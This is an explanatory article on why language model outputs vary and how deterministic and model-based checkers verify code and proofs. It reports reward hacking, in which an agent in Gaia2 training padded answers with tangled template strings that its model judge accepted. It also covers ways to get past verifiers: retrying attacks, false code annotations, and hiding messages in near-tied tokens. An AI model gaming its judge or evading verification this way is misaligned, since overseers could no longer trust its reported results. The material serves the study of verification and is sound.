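# Non-determinism in language model output and its verification by deterministic checkers

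## What is being checked when a language model's output is verified?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what should come next. Two runs on the same input can produce different outputs, a property called non-determinism. This worries people who have to certify, for example, that software has no security holes or that a proof is correct, because a certificate seems to be worth little if repeating the inspection might give a different result. Language models now write code and proofs that somebody has to check, and developers also use them to do the checking.

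Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026), in *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, measured how consistently a language model reports security flaws when it checks the same code repeatedly. They asked Claude, Anthropic's language model, to look for flaws in ten small JavaScript applications, and sent the same request five times to each of five configurations of the model. They compared the results with those of a conventional scanner, which applies fixed rules and returns the same list on every run. Of Claude's 158 findings that matched the scanner's list, counted separately for each configuration, 134 appeared in all five runs. Of its 161 other findings, 80 appeared in only one run. A developer who sends the same request twice may therefore be told of a flaw only once. Tal and colleagues work for Snyk, which sells the scanner, but they do not present its list as the truth, and they think at least one of Claude's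 other findings was a real flaw that the scanner missed.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude wrote proofs that compiled code from 123 open-source libraries has certain security properties. Rocq checked the proofs. It is a proof assistant, a fixed program with no language model inside, in which people or other programs write proofs and which checks each step mechanically. No such proof can pass while the code still breaks the property, and according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report on the project, Claude prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs along the way. Claude might have written a different proof on another run, but Rocq would have checked it by the same rules.

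### Where the variation comes from

A language model works in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position in the text, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. The software that runs the model then picks a token, a step called sampling, usually by a random draw weighted by those probabilities. The software appends the token to the text and repeats the process, so one different token early in an answer can change everything after it.

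A setting called temperature controls how strongly the random choice of each token favours those with the highest scores. The software divides each score z by the temperature T, and the token's probability is then proportional to exp(z/T). Suppose a model is about to write the word that gives its verdict, and "vulnerable" scores one point higher than "safe", with every other token negligible. At a temperature of 1, the model writes "vulnerable" 73% of the time, and two runs disagree in about 39% of cases. At 0.5, the figures are 88% and 21%. At zero, the software always takes the top token, so runs should agree, but in practice some still differ for numerical reasons. Users also cannot always lower the temperature. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) notes that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, do not offer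 the setting.

How much a security verdict varies between runs depends heavily on the model and the task. *Adaptive Hierarchical Evaluation of LLMs and SAST tools for CWE Prediction* (2026) ran a range of models three times on the same code and measured how often all three runs identified the same weaknesses. Agreement ranged from 8%, for a small model, to 82%. In *The History Is the Detector* (2026), ten identical scans of the image library Pillow reported between 125 and 147 findings. The first stage of the scan, conventional pattern matching, produced the same 30,594 matches every time, so the differences arose in the second stage, where a language model judges which matches are bugs. Of the findings that rested on several of the model's judgments within a run, 73% appeared in all ten runs, compared with 16% of those that rested on a single judgment.

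### Three complaints in one word

Someone who objects that a language model is "non-deterministic" may mean that its output varies between runs, that a small change in input changes the answer, or that the answer is wrong. These faults have different remedies. Rabanser and colleagues, who tested 15 models as agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools), measure them separately. For consistency, they run each task several times, take the share p of runs that succeed, and compute (2p − 1)². An agent scores 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds in half its runs. For robustness, they reword the instructions, for example from "cancel my subscription" to "end my plan", and measure how much accuracy falls. Scores on these measures do not always rise together. Smaller models often matched or beat larger ones on consistency, which the researchers attribute to the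 larger models having more than one way to reach a solution.

A theorem often has more than one correct proof. In *Lean*, MIT lecture notes on the proof assistant of that name, Freer and Subramanian (2026) prove a small theorem about access control: if a list of rules contains a "deny", the system denies access, whatever else is on the list. They write the proof as a recursive program, then as a series of commands to Lean, and then with the steps spelled out for a human reader. Lean accepts all three. A model that wrote one of these proofs on one run and another on the next would be non-deterministic but correct both times.

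Sensitivity to the input can be just as harmless. A model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt might make a function catch exceptions when asked to "add error handling" but return error codes when asked to "handle errors", and either solution may be perfectly good. Measured cases tend to be more harmful. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Identify and Reason About Security Vulnerabilities (Yet?)* (2023) found that changing whitespace or renaming a function could make a model reason incorrectly about code that still did the same thing. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) changed only the analysis notes that came with the code. A false note that a missing safety check was present lowered the detection of real vulnerabilities by as much as 19 percentage points.

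In the Snyk test, Claude made the same error in all 25 runs on one of the ten applications. It reported an SQL injection, an attack in which text typed by the user carries commands to the database. The application does build a database query from user text, which is a classic cause of SQL injection, but it has no database to attack. The function that receives the query just prints it and returns an empty list. In another application, Claude also reported an SQL injection in every run. The scanner did not list that one, but Claude was probably right.

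Variation in a model's answers is evidence of error when the question has only one correct answer. If a model is asked repeatedly whether the same unchanged function has a given flaw, and it answers both "yes" and "no", at least one of those answers is wrong. A request for a program or a proof usually has many correct answers, so variation alone is not evidence of error there.

### Checkers and the errors they make

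The generator is whatever produces the candidate output, here usually a language model. A checker is a procedure that accepts or rejects the candidate. A deterministic checker, such as Rocq, always gives the same verdict on the same candidate. If a language model produces the verdict, the checker is called a model-based verifier.

A deterministic checker does not make the whole process repeatable. In *Securing AI-Generated Code*, Surikov (2026) had four Claude models write Python programs from the same 26 requests and then repair them, ten times in each of two set-ups. Two conventional scanners rated each result as a pass, partial pass or fail. On average, the most common verdict for a request covered about 81% of the runs, and only about 8 of the 26 requests got the same verdict every time. The scanners stayed the same between runs, so the differences in verdicts came from changes in the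 programs.

A checker also needs a specification, which is an exact statement of the property that an output must have. Without one, it can be hard to say whether an output is wrong. In *Can chatbots craft correct code?*, the security firm Trail of Bits asked three leading models to translate a tiny C function, which adds one to a whole number, into Python. All three gave the same translation, which Trail of Bits counts as subtly wrong. In C, the result is undefined when the number is already the largest that fits, whereas Python returns a bigger number. The translation would pass a specification that requires agreement only where C defines a result, but it would fail one that requires the number to wrap round because other code relies on that. Trail of Bits concedes that nobody can translate the function exactly without knowing what its developer expected.

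Given a specification, a checker can be right in two ways and wrong in two.

| | Checker accepts | Checker rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Output meets the specification | Correct acceptance | False rejection |
| Output breaks the specification | False acceptance | Correct rejection |

A checker is sound if it never makes a false acceptance, and complete if it never makes a false rejection. (Terms vary by field; *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration* (2018) uses "precise" instead of "complete".) Either property is trivial to achieve alone, since a checker that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete.

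Requiring a verifier to be sound, meaning that it never accepts a faulty chain of reasoning, can greatly increase the number of mistakes made while learning to check. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) considers an algorithm that learns to check chains of reasoning, starting from a finite set of possible verifiers. If the algorithm may both accept faulty chains and reject correct ones, the number of mistakes it needs to make grows only with the logarithm of the size of the set, which is about ten for 1,000 verifiers. If it must never accept a faulty chain, then for some sets of 1,000 verifiers it will make at least 999 mistakes, all of them rejections of correct chains.

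Most checkers in everyday use are neither sound nor complete, so it is useful to measure their error rates. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong outputs that a checker accepts. People easily confuse it with the share of accepted outputs that are wrong, which also depends on how often the generator is wrong. If a checker with a false acceptance rate of 5% and no false rejections checks 1,000 programs, 100 of them faulty, it accepts 905, of which 5 are faulty (about one in 180). If 900 are faulty, it accepts 145, of which 45 are faulty (nearly one in three).

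### Why security asks for more than accuracy

Ordinary quality control works with averages. A manufacturer tests a sample, estimates how often the product fails in normal use, and decides whether that rate is acceptable. Even very strict targets can take this form. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's aim of at most one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. An average-case requirement like this means that an input x, drawn at random from normal use, must lead to a failure with probability below some small ε. It makes sense as long as nobody is choosing x.

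In security, an attacker looks for an input on which the system fails and then uses it every time, so its rarity in normal use offers no protection. The requirement has to hold for every input x that the attacker could supply, which makes it a worst-case requirement. A model-based verifier that catches 99% of the flaws in a test set has met an average-case standard, and that figure gives no bound on how well it will catch flaws designed to get past it. Rabanser and colleagues limit their work to natural variation and accidental faults and exclude attacks. They also keep the severity of harm out of their overall reliability score, because an average would hide the risk from an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%.

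Randomness also means that an attacker can succeed by repeating an attack that failed. *Non deterministic nature of prompt injection*, by the security consultancy NCC Group, deals with hostile text that tries to make a model follow an attacker's instructions. An application can resist such text on the first attempt and fail when the attacker sends exactly the same text again. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, in 100 attempts and above 99% in 500.

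The proofs that Claude wrote for Rocq are worst-case statements about 239 entry points that Google's OSS-Fuzz project already used for fuzzing, a method that runs a program on generated inputs to try to make it crash. Fuzzing tests only a sample of the possible inputs. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that no input under 64 megabytes, including one chosen by an attacker, can cause a crash within a mathematical model of the processor and operating system. The guarantee does not cover larger inputs or real machines that depart from the model.

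A checker can use randomness and still give a worst-case guarantee. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework* (2026) describes checkers that test a claim by putting random challenges to whoever makes it. For six families of problems, the probability that such a checker accepts a false claim is below 2⁻²³, about one in eight million, whatever strategy the other side uses. This probability comes from the checker's own random draws, which an attacker cannot influence. In the earlier example, the model-based verifier's 99% depended on the choice of test cases, and an attacker can replace those.

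### The two positions

On one view, a verifier built on a language model is unpredictable because the model is, so its approval cannot certify that anything is secure. *Can chatbots craft correct code?* attributes this problem to the loss of a guarantee that compilers give. *Adaptive Hierarchical Evaluation of LLMs and SAST tools for CWE Prediction* argues that a model cannot provide reliable feedback if its assessments of identical code differ.

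On the other view, only the checker has to be predictable. If a sound, fixed program accepts an output, it does not matter how unpredictable the source was. Freer and Subramanian take this position on proofs in Lean, and Haldar, in *But LLMs are not deterministic!*, extends it to engineering in general, which has always built predictable systems from unpredictable parts.

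## Would a model that always gives the same answer be trustworthy?

A language model that always gives the same answer may still be unfit to certify anything, because that answer may be wrong. Engineers can now stop a model's output from varying. This usually slows the model down, but consistent output helps with debugging and audits.

### Why output varies at temperature zero

A temperature of zero removes the random draw, but the scores can still change slightly between runs because of rounding. Computers usually store fractions as floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits, about 16 in the common 64-bit format. As a result, the order of operations can change the answer to a sum such as 0.1 + 10²⁰ − 10²⁰. If the computer works from left to right, it first adds 0.1 to 10²⁰. The exact result has 22 digits, so the 0.1 is lost in rounding, and subtracting 10²⁰ leaves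 0. If it calculates 10²⁰ − 10²⁰ first, it gets 0, and adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

This example comes from *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 blog post by Thinking Machines Lab. The post also gives a less extreme example, in which a program added eight numbers in random orders and got 102 different totals, though the numbers should add up to zero.

A language model computes its scores with an enormous number of additions, which a graphics processor (GPU) divides among its many cores. The order of these additions can change the output, and in normal use it depends on how many requests the server is handling. It hardly ever depends on which core finishes first, although that is a common explanation for why the output varies. When Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, it got exactly the same bits every time.

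Servers process requests in batches because this is much faster than taking them one by one. With a large batch, each core can compute whole sums by itself, but with a small one, the software may split each long sum across several cores to keep them all busy. The same request can therefore go through a different sequence of additions depending on the server's load, which the sender cannot see or control. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that the number of other requests in a batch affected the result, but their text did not. Cankaya also found a few GPU programs that add partial results in whatever order they finish, all of them for models with weights compressed to whole numbers. Results from these programs varied even when everything else stayed fixed.

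The rounding differences are tiny and usually change nothing, but they matter when two tokens are so nearly tied for the top score that rounding decides which one the model picks. Thinking Machines Lab asked Alibaba's open model Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 distinct answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

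Both birthplaces are correct, so that split was harmless. Reasoning models are more vulnerable to rounding differences because their intermediate steps are long. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes how small rounding differences in the early tokens can lead to different chains of thought and change the model's accuracy.

### The price of repeatable output

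Thinking Machines Lab removed the variation by rewriting the relevant GPU programs to do each sum in the same order whatever the batch size. With these batch-invariant programs, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds in normal mode and 55 seconds in the first repeatable version. Improving one component cut the repeatable version's time to 42 seconds.

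SGLang, an open-source program for running language models on servers, adopted the approach in the same month (LMSYS, *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*, 2025). In tests reported in *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), its repeatable mode processed between 24% and 36% fewer tokens per second than its normal mode. If even one request in a batch needs a repeatable answer, the whole batch has to go through the slower programs. With 11 requests in progress, SGLang normally produced 931 tokens per second, but the rate fell to 415 when one of the 11 needed a repeatable answer.

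LLM-42, the system that Gond and colleagues built, avoids this by generating text the fast way and correcting it afterwards. It relies on two observations. Rounding rarely changes a token, and most GPU programs add in the same order whenever the input has the same size. The system works in a loop:

1. It generates a run of tokens, say 64, in the normal way, in whatever batch happens to be available.
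2. It feeds those tokens back through the same model in a block of fixed size. The fixed size means that the additions always happen in the same order, so this second pass gives the same result on every run.
3. It compares the two passes and keeps the tokens up to the first mismatch. At the mismatch it takes the token from the second pass, discards everything after it, and continues from there.
4. It also replaces the intermediate results stored during the fast pass with those from the second pass, because small differences left there could affect later tokens.

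The user sees only tokens that have been through the second pass. Every pass yields at least one new token, so the process cannot get stuck. With one repeatable request among 11, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens per second, within 3% of the normal rate. When every request had to be repeatable and all were available from the start, it threw away and recomputed under 3% of tokens in all but one test, and 10.97% in that test. The share was higher when requests arrived over time, because the batch size then changed more often. Gond and colleagues call the second pass "verification", but it only checks that the model would produce the same text again, so insecure code can pass.

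Making output repeatable may also slow models down less than it used to. Cankaya notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek reports minimal slowdown from the batch-invariant programs it wrote for its V4 models. Output can be repeatable even at temperatures above zero, because the "random" draws come from a formula that turns a starting number, called a seed, into a sequence that looks random. If the scores and the seed are the same, the draws produce the same text.

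### What repeatability is good for

Repeatable output makes faults easier to find. Gond and colleagues mention bugs that appear only when a request is processed in a particular kind of batch, which are very hard to track down if the output also varies for other reasons. Developers who rerun the same tests after each software change need to know whether a new result comes from the change or from rounding. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) adds that auditors in finance, healthcare and law need to be able to reproduce a model's answers exactly.

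Repeatability is less useful for finding out whether code is secure. If a model detects a certain flaw in half of its runs, five independent runs have a 97% chance of catching it at least once (1 − 0.5⁵). If engineers make the same model fully repeatable, it will either report the flaw on every run or miss it on every run, and rerunning it won't show which. Repeatability does stop an attacker from succeeding by resending a failed attack unchanged. But it also means that an attack that works once will work every time, and if the model is public, the attacker can find one in private.

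Repeatability also applies only to identical inputs, and it is easy to mistake different inputs for identical ones. Cooper and colleagues tested Llama 3.2, whose standard prompt format inserts the current date, so tests that ran past midnight sent the model different text for what looked like the same prompt. Up to 37.6% of prompts seemed to give different answers on different GPUs for this reason alone, until the researchers held the date constant.

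### Replaying a text to find out where it came from

Repeatability also makes it possible to check that a text came from the model that is supposed to have written it. Companies that rent out access to a model can save money by secretly running a compressed version, or introduce bugs without noticing. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, mention a fault at Anthropic that went undetected for weeks. It kept the model from choosing the most likely tokens, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in answers to English prompts.

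Karvonen and colleagues propose a method that needs a trusted copy of the model and the seed that the provider used. The checker feeds the prompt and the whole answer into the copy, which can process all the tokens at once and so runs faster than the original generation. At each position, the copy gives every possible token i a score ℓᵢ, and the seed determines a random number gᵢ for it. The provider's software should have picked the token with the highest value of ℓᵢ + T·gᵢ, where T is the temperature. If the provider's token differs, the checker measures how far its value falls below the highest.

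When the provider is honest, over 98% of tokens match, and the rest tend to fall short by very little because rounding reversed a near-tie. A changed model produces more and larger mismatches. Averaged over 300 tokens, the shortfall separated honest answers almost perfectly from those of a model compressed to 4 bits per weight.

Chong, Ohsaki and Ng (2025), in *Tractable Asymmetric Verification for Large Language Models via Deterministic Replicability*, check an answer by regenerating only parts of it, which must match the original exactly. They took 32 seconds to generate a 792-token answer and 2.6 seconds to regenerate its last 50 tokens. Several people can share the work by checking random segments. If someone has tampered with 2 of an answer's 20 segments, and ten people each check two segments at random, the chance that at least one finds the tampering is about 88%.

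Exact matching failed when Chong and colleagues generated text on one model of GPU and checked it on another. Cooper and colleagues explain that the software runs different programs on different GPUs, and these add numbers in different orders. Modern Nvidia GPUs also have special circuits for multiplying matrices, whose rounding is undocumented and changes from one generation to the next. Even batch-invariant programs can therefore give different results on two types of GPU. *BlockLock* (2026), a newer method for making output repeatable, guarantees identical scores only within one set-up, and each type of GPU counts as a separate set-up.

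There are two ways around this. Cooper and colleagues wrote programs that avoid the special circuits and set the order of addition by matrix size alone. In seven test multiplications, three types of GPU always gave identical bits, whereas with an earlier method the three never all agreed. The new programs cover only the model's linear layers, which do most of its arithmetic. Cankaya leaves the GPU software unchanged and has the provider record what determines the rounding: the GPU type, the weights, the software versions, how the model is split across GPUs, and the batch size at each step. Someone without the same hardware can then imitate it on an ordinary processor. For one kind of layer in a small model, the imitation matched four types of GPU bit for bit.

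Cankaya wants exact matches because the work concerns agreements between rival states to limit AI development, where one side might run forbidden computations and pass off the traces as rounding. If inspectors accept approximate matches, the cheater can also hide messages in the choice between nearly tied tokens. Requiring exact matches prevents both, and inspectors need to check only a sample. If a state misreports 0.1% of its records, inspectors who recompute 3,200 records have about a 96% chance of catching it.

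A successful replay shows which model, prompt and settings produced a text, but not whether the text is true or whether a program in it is safe to run. Chong and colleagues acknowledge that their method records who generated what but does not reduce hallucinations (confident false statements). A bank could use it to prove that the approved model wrote a report even if everything in the report is wrong.

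### What a compiler promises

A compiler translates source code into instructions that a processor can run. In December 2025, Trail of Bits discussed a comparison popular among developers who build with AI. Forty years ago, some programmers distrusted C because it gave them less control than writing the processor's instructions themselves. Developers who make the comparison argue that those programmers were wrong, and that people who distrust code from language models are wrong in the same way.

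Trail of Bits replies that compilers offer a guarantee that language models lack. It calls the difference "determinism", but it describes a stronger guarantee, semantic preservation. A compiler may rearrange a loop or choose where to store a number, but the compiled program must still do what the source code means, and if it doesn't, the compiler has a bug.

Consistency and correctness are separate properties. A compiler with a bug can mistranslate a program the same way every time. A compiler that chose storage locations at random would produce a different translation on each run, but all of them could be correct.

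The firm's own test with the C function that adds one shows the difference between consistency and correctness. The three models (Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2) consistently gave the same Python translation, which departs from the original only at the largest number the C function can take (2,147,483,647 on most machines). None of their answers mentioned this, and running them again would probably not have revealed it.

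In another case, a user asked Claude to fix a crash in Vendetect, a Trail of Bits tool that looks for code copied from one project to another. Claude blamed a recursive function, one that calls itself, and rewrote it. The crash disappeared, but Vendetect no longer found anything, and its tests failed. The original function had been fine. The crash came from two files in the user's project whose names differed only in their capital letters, which the Mac's file system could not tell apart. A model that always gives the same answer could have made the same wrong diagnosis just as confidently. The tests caught the mistake because they checked what the program did.

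Compilers, too, guarantee only the properties that a programmer can state in the language. For example, code that handles secret keys should take the same time whatever the key is, because an attacker could otherwise work out the key by timing the code. Most programming languages have no way to express this requirement, so a compiler may produce faster code that no longer meets it. Trail of Bits has written extensions to LLVM, a widely used set of compiler components, to preserve this property.

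Haldar thinks the complaint that language models are non-deterministic misses the point, because many parts of computers behave unpredictably. Many programming languages, for example, translate a program while it is running and decide which parts to optimise based on how people are using it. The instructions the processor runs can then differ from run to run, and nobody minds as long as the program behaves correctly.

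Let x be a request and y an output. Determinism means that the same x always leads to the same y. The user needs a relation R(x, y) to hold, for example that y is a Python function that behaves like the C function x wherever C defines a result. A model can have either property without the other. If R holds for every y the user accepts, it does not matter whether another run would have given a different y.

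Trail of Bits is closer to this view than its emphasis on determinism suggests. Its main proposal for the future is tools that prove a model's changes preserve the code's intended behaviour, and such tools would work just as well on varying output. It also points out that somebody has to define R, a problem Haldar's answer leaves open. A request such as "fix the authentication bug" does not specify what a fixed version would do or which attackers it must withstand. Haldar suggests running the code and comparing the results with the intended ones, but this would have exposed the difference in the adding function only if somebody had thought to try the largest number. Ruling out such gaps takes a sound checker, which can do so only for properties that somebody has written down.

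### Putting bounds on the generator

Some researchers try to verify the generator itself by calculating how likely it is to produce an output that breaks a rule. Estimating this by generating many answers and counting the bad ones gives a result that changes from one sample to the next and can miss rare failures. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) instead calculates limits that are certain to contain the true probability for a given prompt.

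BEAVER, their program, gets the probability of a whole answer by multiplying the probabilities that the model gives to its tokens. All possible answers together form a tree that branches at each token, and BEAVER explores it from the top:

1. It picks the unfinished text with the highest probability so far.
2. It runs the model once on that text to get the probability of each possible next token, which adds a new set of branches.
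3. When a branch reaches a complete answer, a deterministic checker decides whether the answer obeys the rule.
4. It updates two totals. The lower bound is the combined probability of all the answers found to obey the rule. The upper bound is 1 minus the combined probability of those found to break it.

Suppose BEAVER has found acceptable answers with a total probability of 0.5 and unacceptable ones with a total of 0.2. The remaining 0.3 belongs to branches it has not yet explored, whose answers could be acceptable or unacceptable. The model's chance of obeying the rule is therefore between 0.5 and 0.8. The bounds start at 0 and 1, are always valid, and can only get tighter, so the user can stop at any time. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that if BEAVER always explores the most likely branch next, no other order resolves every branch above a chosen probability in fewer runs of the model.

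To test whether models write secure code, the researchers took 32 fragments of C and C++ from a public benchmark, each ending just before a line that the benchmark labels insecure. They combined the fragments with instructions meant to provoke bad behaviour, drew 300 of the resulting prompts at random, and asked five open models for the next line. They used pattern-matching rules to identify insecure completions. They called a prompt "risky" if the model had a more than 10% chance of writing insecure code, and "safe" otherwise.

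| Model | Risky | Safe | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 97 | 57 | 146 |
| Qwen3-4B | 103 | 54 | 143 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 117 | 59 | 124 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 120 | 19 | 161 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 155 | 25 | 120 |

Because the prompts were a random sample, we can infer with 95% confidence that at least 27% of the prompts in the larger collection are risky for every one of the five models, and at least 46% are risky for Llama. The test also gives a reason not to judge a model by its reasoning. In two reasoning models, 22% and 49% of the chains of thought with acceptable draft code led to a final answer that BEAVER certified as risky.

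BEAVER has considerable limits. It needs the model's probabilities, so it works on open models and for companies that test their own, but outsiders cannot use it on a model they reach only over the internet. In the code test, answers stopped after 32 tokens, about a line of code, and 40% to 54% of the prompts still went undecided. The number of branches grows quickly with length, and real programs run to thousands of tokens. The bounds apply only to sampling at temperature 1 and to the prompts tested. They also depend on the checker, because any insecure line its rules fail to recognise counts towards the safe total.

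Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, had earlier tried a related approach based on probabilistic model checking, an established way to calculate how likely a system is to reach a given state. Here each possible text is a state. To keep the number of states manageable, they follow only the most likely tokens at each step, for instance until these cover 80% of the probability or there are 15 of them. In one test, they calculated a 3.65% probability that Mistral-7B would use male terms in the five tokens after "The player won because". The calculation covered about 255,000 states and took more than 13 hours.

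That figure covers only the texts the method followed. Keeping 80% of the probability at each of five steps can leave as little as a third of the total (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), and less if the limit of 15 tokens is reached first, so a result of zero does not mean that the model never produces such a text. BEAVER also drops unlikely branches to save memory, but its bounds remain valid because it adds the probability of those branches to the upper bound.

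Even a good result from BEAVER doesn't show whether a particular answer is safe, because a prompt that it certifies as safe may still lead to insecure code one time in ten. Anyone who has the checker that BEAVER uses can run it directly on each answer, which takes far less computing and works for any model. BEAVER's bounds are most useful when nobody can be relied on to run the checker. Wadhwa and colleagues have this case in mind, since people who download an open model can remove any filter that comes with it.

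## What goes wrong when the verifier is itself a language model?

Nobody has written a deterministic checker for most of the things people want from a program or a text, so developers often ask a second language model to judge what the first one produced. According to the inheritance argument, such a verdict cannot certify that anything is secure, because the verifier inherits the weaknesses of the model inside it. The argument has four premises:

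1. The verdict is a sample, and another run on the same candidate might have ended differently.
2. The verifier accepts some wrong outputs.
3. An attacker can try again after a rejection, or search for an output that gets through.
4. The generator and the verifier may share blind spots, so the verifier tends to miss the very mistakes that the generator tends to make.

The argument depends little on its first premise, though that premise gets most of the attention. The other three can hold even if the verifier gives the same answer every time.

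### How much verdicts vary

Neef, Jungnickel and colleagues (2026) had six models search four WordPress plugins (add-ons for websites), each with one publicly documented flaw, in *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection*. They wrote five prompts and ran every combination of model, plugin and prompt three times. They call a model consistent on a plugin and prompt if all three runs found the flaw or all three missed it. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models had the lowest consistency, at 50% of plugin-prompt pairs, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest, at 95%.

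Overall scores can hide this variation. Qwen 3.5 found the flaw in exactly 35% of cases in each of the three rounds, but its result changed between rounds in half of the cases. Consistency did not guarantee quality either, since Gemini also had the most cases in which it missed the flaw in every round.

Results vary on larger programs too. In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) used 24 set-ups to scan a program that companies use in production, running each set-up twice. The number of flaws found in both runs, divided by the number found in at least one, ranged from 0.35 to 0.83, where 1 would mean identical lists. The security company Semgrep reports in *Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* that three identical runs on one application produced 3, 6 and 11 findings.

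In *The History Is the Detector*, the ten scans of Pillow varied less in how many findings they reported than in which ones. Together they reported 243 different findings, of which 56 appeared in all ten scans and 55 in only one. The model gave the same verdict every time on 93% of the 8,115 pieces of code it judged, so the disagreement came from a fairly small number of borderline cases.

*Agentic Security* (2026) explains why two runs of an agent rarely take the same path. If an agent makes L sampled decisions during a scan, such as which file to open next, and each has a probability of at most κ of coming out the same way again, the probability that two runs agree on all of them is at most κᴸ. With κ = 0.99 and 500 decisions, this bound is about 0.7%. Halving the rate at which decisions differ raises it to about 8%, and so does halving the number of decisions, so the formula alone does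 not support the paper's conclusion that taking decisions away from the model helps far more than lowering the temperature. The conclusion still holds in practice, because a developer can often hand a decision to ordinary code, which removes its randomness completely. For example, a lookup table can assign each type of flaw its severity.

The first premise is therefore true of most verifiers in use. Engineers can make it false by making the model's output repeatable, but this may not make the verifier any better. In the largest application in the Snyk test, one configuration of Claude got the same score in all five runs. It also missed every path traversal flaw (one that lets an attacker reach files outside the intended folder) on the scanner's list in every run. Tal and colleagues scored its agreement with the scanner at only 40%, and no other model configuration did better on that application.

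### One acceptance is enough

An attacker can get past a verifier by retrying, as with prompt injection. If the false acceptance rate is 1% and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 63% for 100 attempts and 95% for 300.

The 1% false acceptance rate can come from random verdicts or from fixed gaps in what the verifier catches. If every wrong output has a 1% chance of acceptance on each run, the attacker can submit the same one repeatedly. If the verifier is repeatable and always accepts the same 1% of wrong outputs, the attacker has to vary the output until one gets through. Either way, the first success takes about 100 attempts on average. After that, the repeatable verifier is easier to exploit because it will accept the same output every time. An attacker who wants to get one piece of malicious code past the verifier ten times needs about 1,000 submissions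 if the verdicts are random, but about 109 if they are repeatable.

Real attempts are rarely independent. A small variation on a rejected output often fails for the same reason, which helps the defender. But an attacker can learn from rejections, or start with a trick that works unusually often, such as the false notes about safety checks that Liu and Gao added to code. A developer can limit the number of attempts, and a limit of five lowers the chance of success in the example to 4.9%. The limit helps little if the attacker can practise on a private copy of the verifier.

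The search can happen without an attacker. A coding agent that keeps revising its work until a verifier approves it is searching for an output that passes, and so is a model in training if the verifier determines which outputs are rewarded.

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from training. Gaia2 is a benchmark from Meta in which agents carry out tasks on a simulated smartphone, with apps for email, messages and a calendar. Its verifier compares an agent's actions with a correct solution that a person wrote in advance. Fixed rules compare details that must match exactly, such as which email the agent replied to, and a language model judges details that can vary, such as the wording of the reply.

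The researchers used this verifier to supply the rewards in reinforcement learning, a training method that makes rewarded behaviour more likely. In some tasks, the agent only had to look something up and send the user the answer, so the verdict depended heavily on the language model judge. The agent learned to fill its answers with increasingly complicated strings of code, and the judge accepted them. In one example, the agent had to find which contact shared the most calendar events with the user. It sent a message announcing the result, but with a long, tangled string of template commands in place of the name.

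Froger and colleagues stopped this exploit by having the judge also assess the style of each answer, whatever the task. This check does not rule out other exploits, and training is an efficient way to find any that remain, because every false acceptance makes the model more likely to produce similar output again.

### When most candidates are wrong

On hard problems, where the generator is rarely right, even a false acceptance rate of 1% can be too high. Suppose a model produces 10,000 candidate solutions and 2% of them are right. The verifier accepts all 200 right ones and 1% of the 9,800 wrong ones, which is 98. About a third of the 298 accepted candidates are then wrong. To reduce that share to 1%, the verifier could accept only about one in every 4,900 wrong candidates.

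A coding agent that keeps trying until the verifier approves will face the same odds if its attempts are independent. A third of the time, the solution it ends with is wrong, and the user sees only that the verifier approved it.

Froger and colleagues compared Gaia2's verifier with one that relied on a language model alone, using 450 agent runs that people had already marked as successes or failures. The language-model verifier agreed with the human verdict on 72% of the runs and accepted 83% of the successes, but only 53% of the runs it accepted were successes. These figures imply that about 31% of all the runs were successes and that the language-model verifier accepted about a third of the failures.

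With weaker agents, the same error rates would make a larger share of the accepted runs failures. Llama 3.3 70B, the weakest model on the benchmark, completed 4.4% of the tasks. If a verifier accepted 83% of its successes and a third of its failures, about nine in ten accepted runs would be failures. The verifier that combined fixed rules with a model did far better on the 450 runs. It recognised 95% of the successes, and 99% of the runs it accepted were successful.

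### Votes and shared blind spots

One remedy for an unreliable verdict is to collect several and take the majority. If each verdict is right 90% of the time and the errors are independent, a majority of three is right 97.2% of the time (0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1), and a majority of five is right 99.1% of the time.

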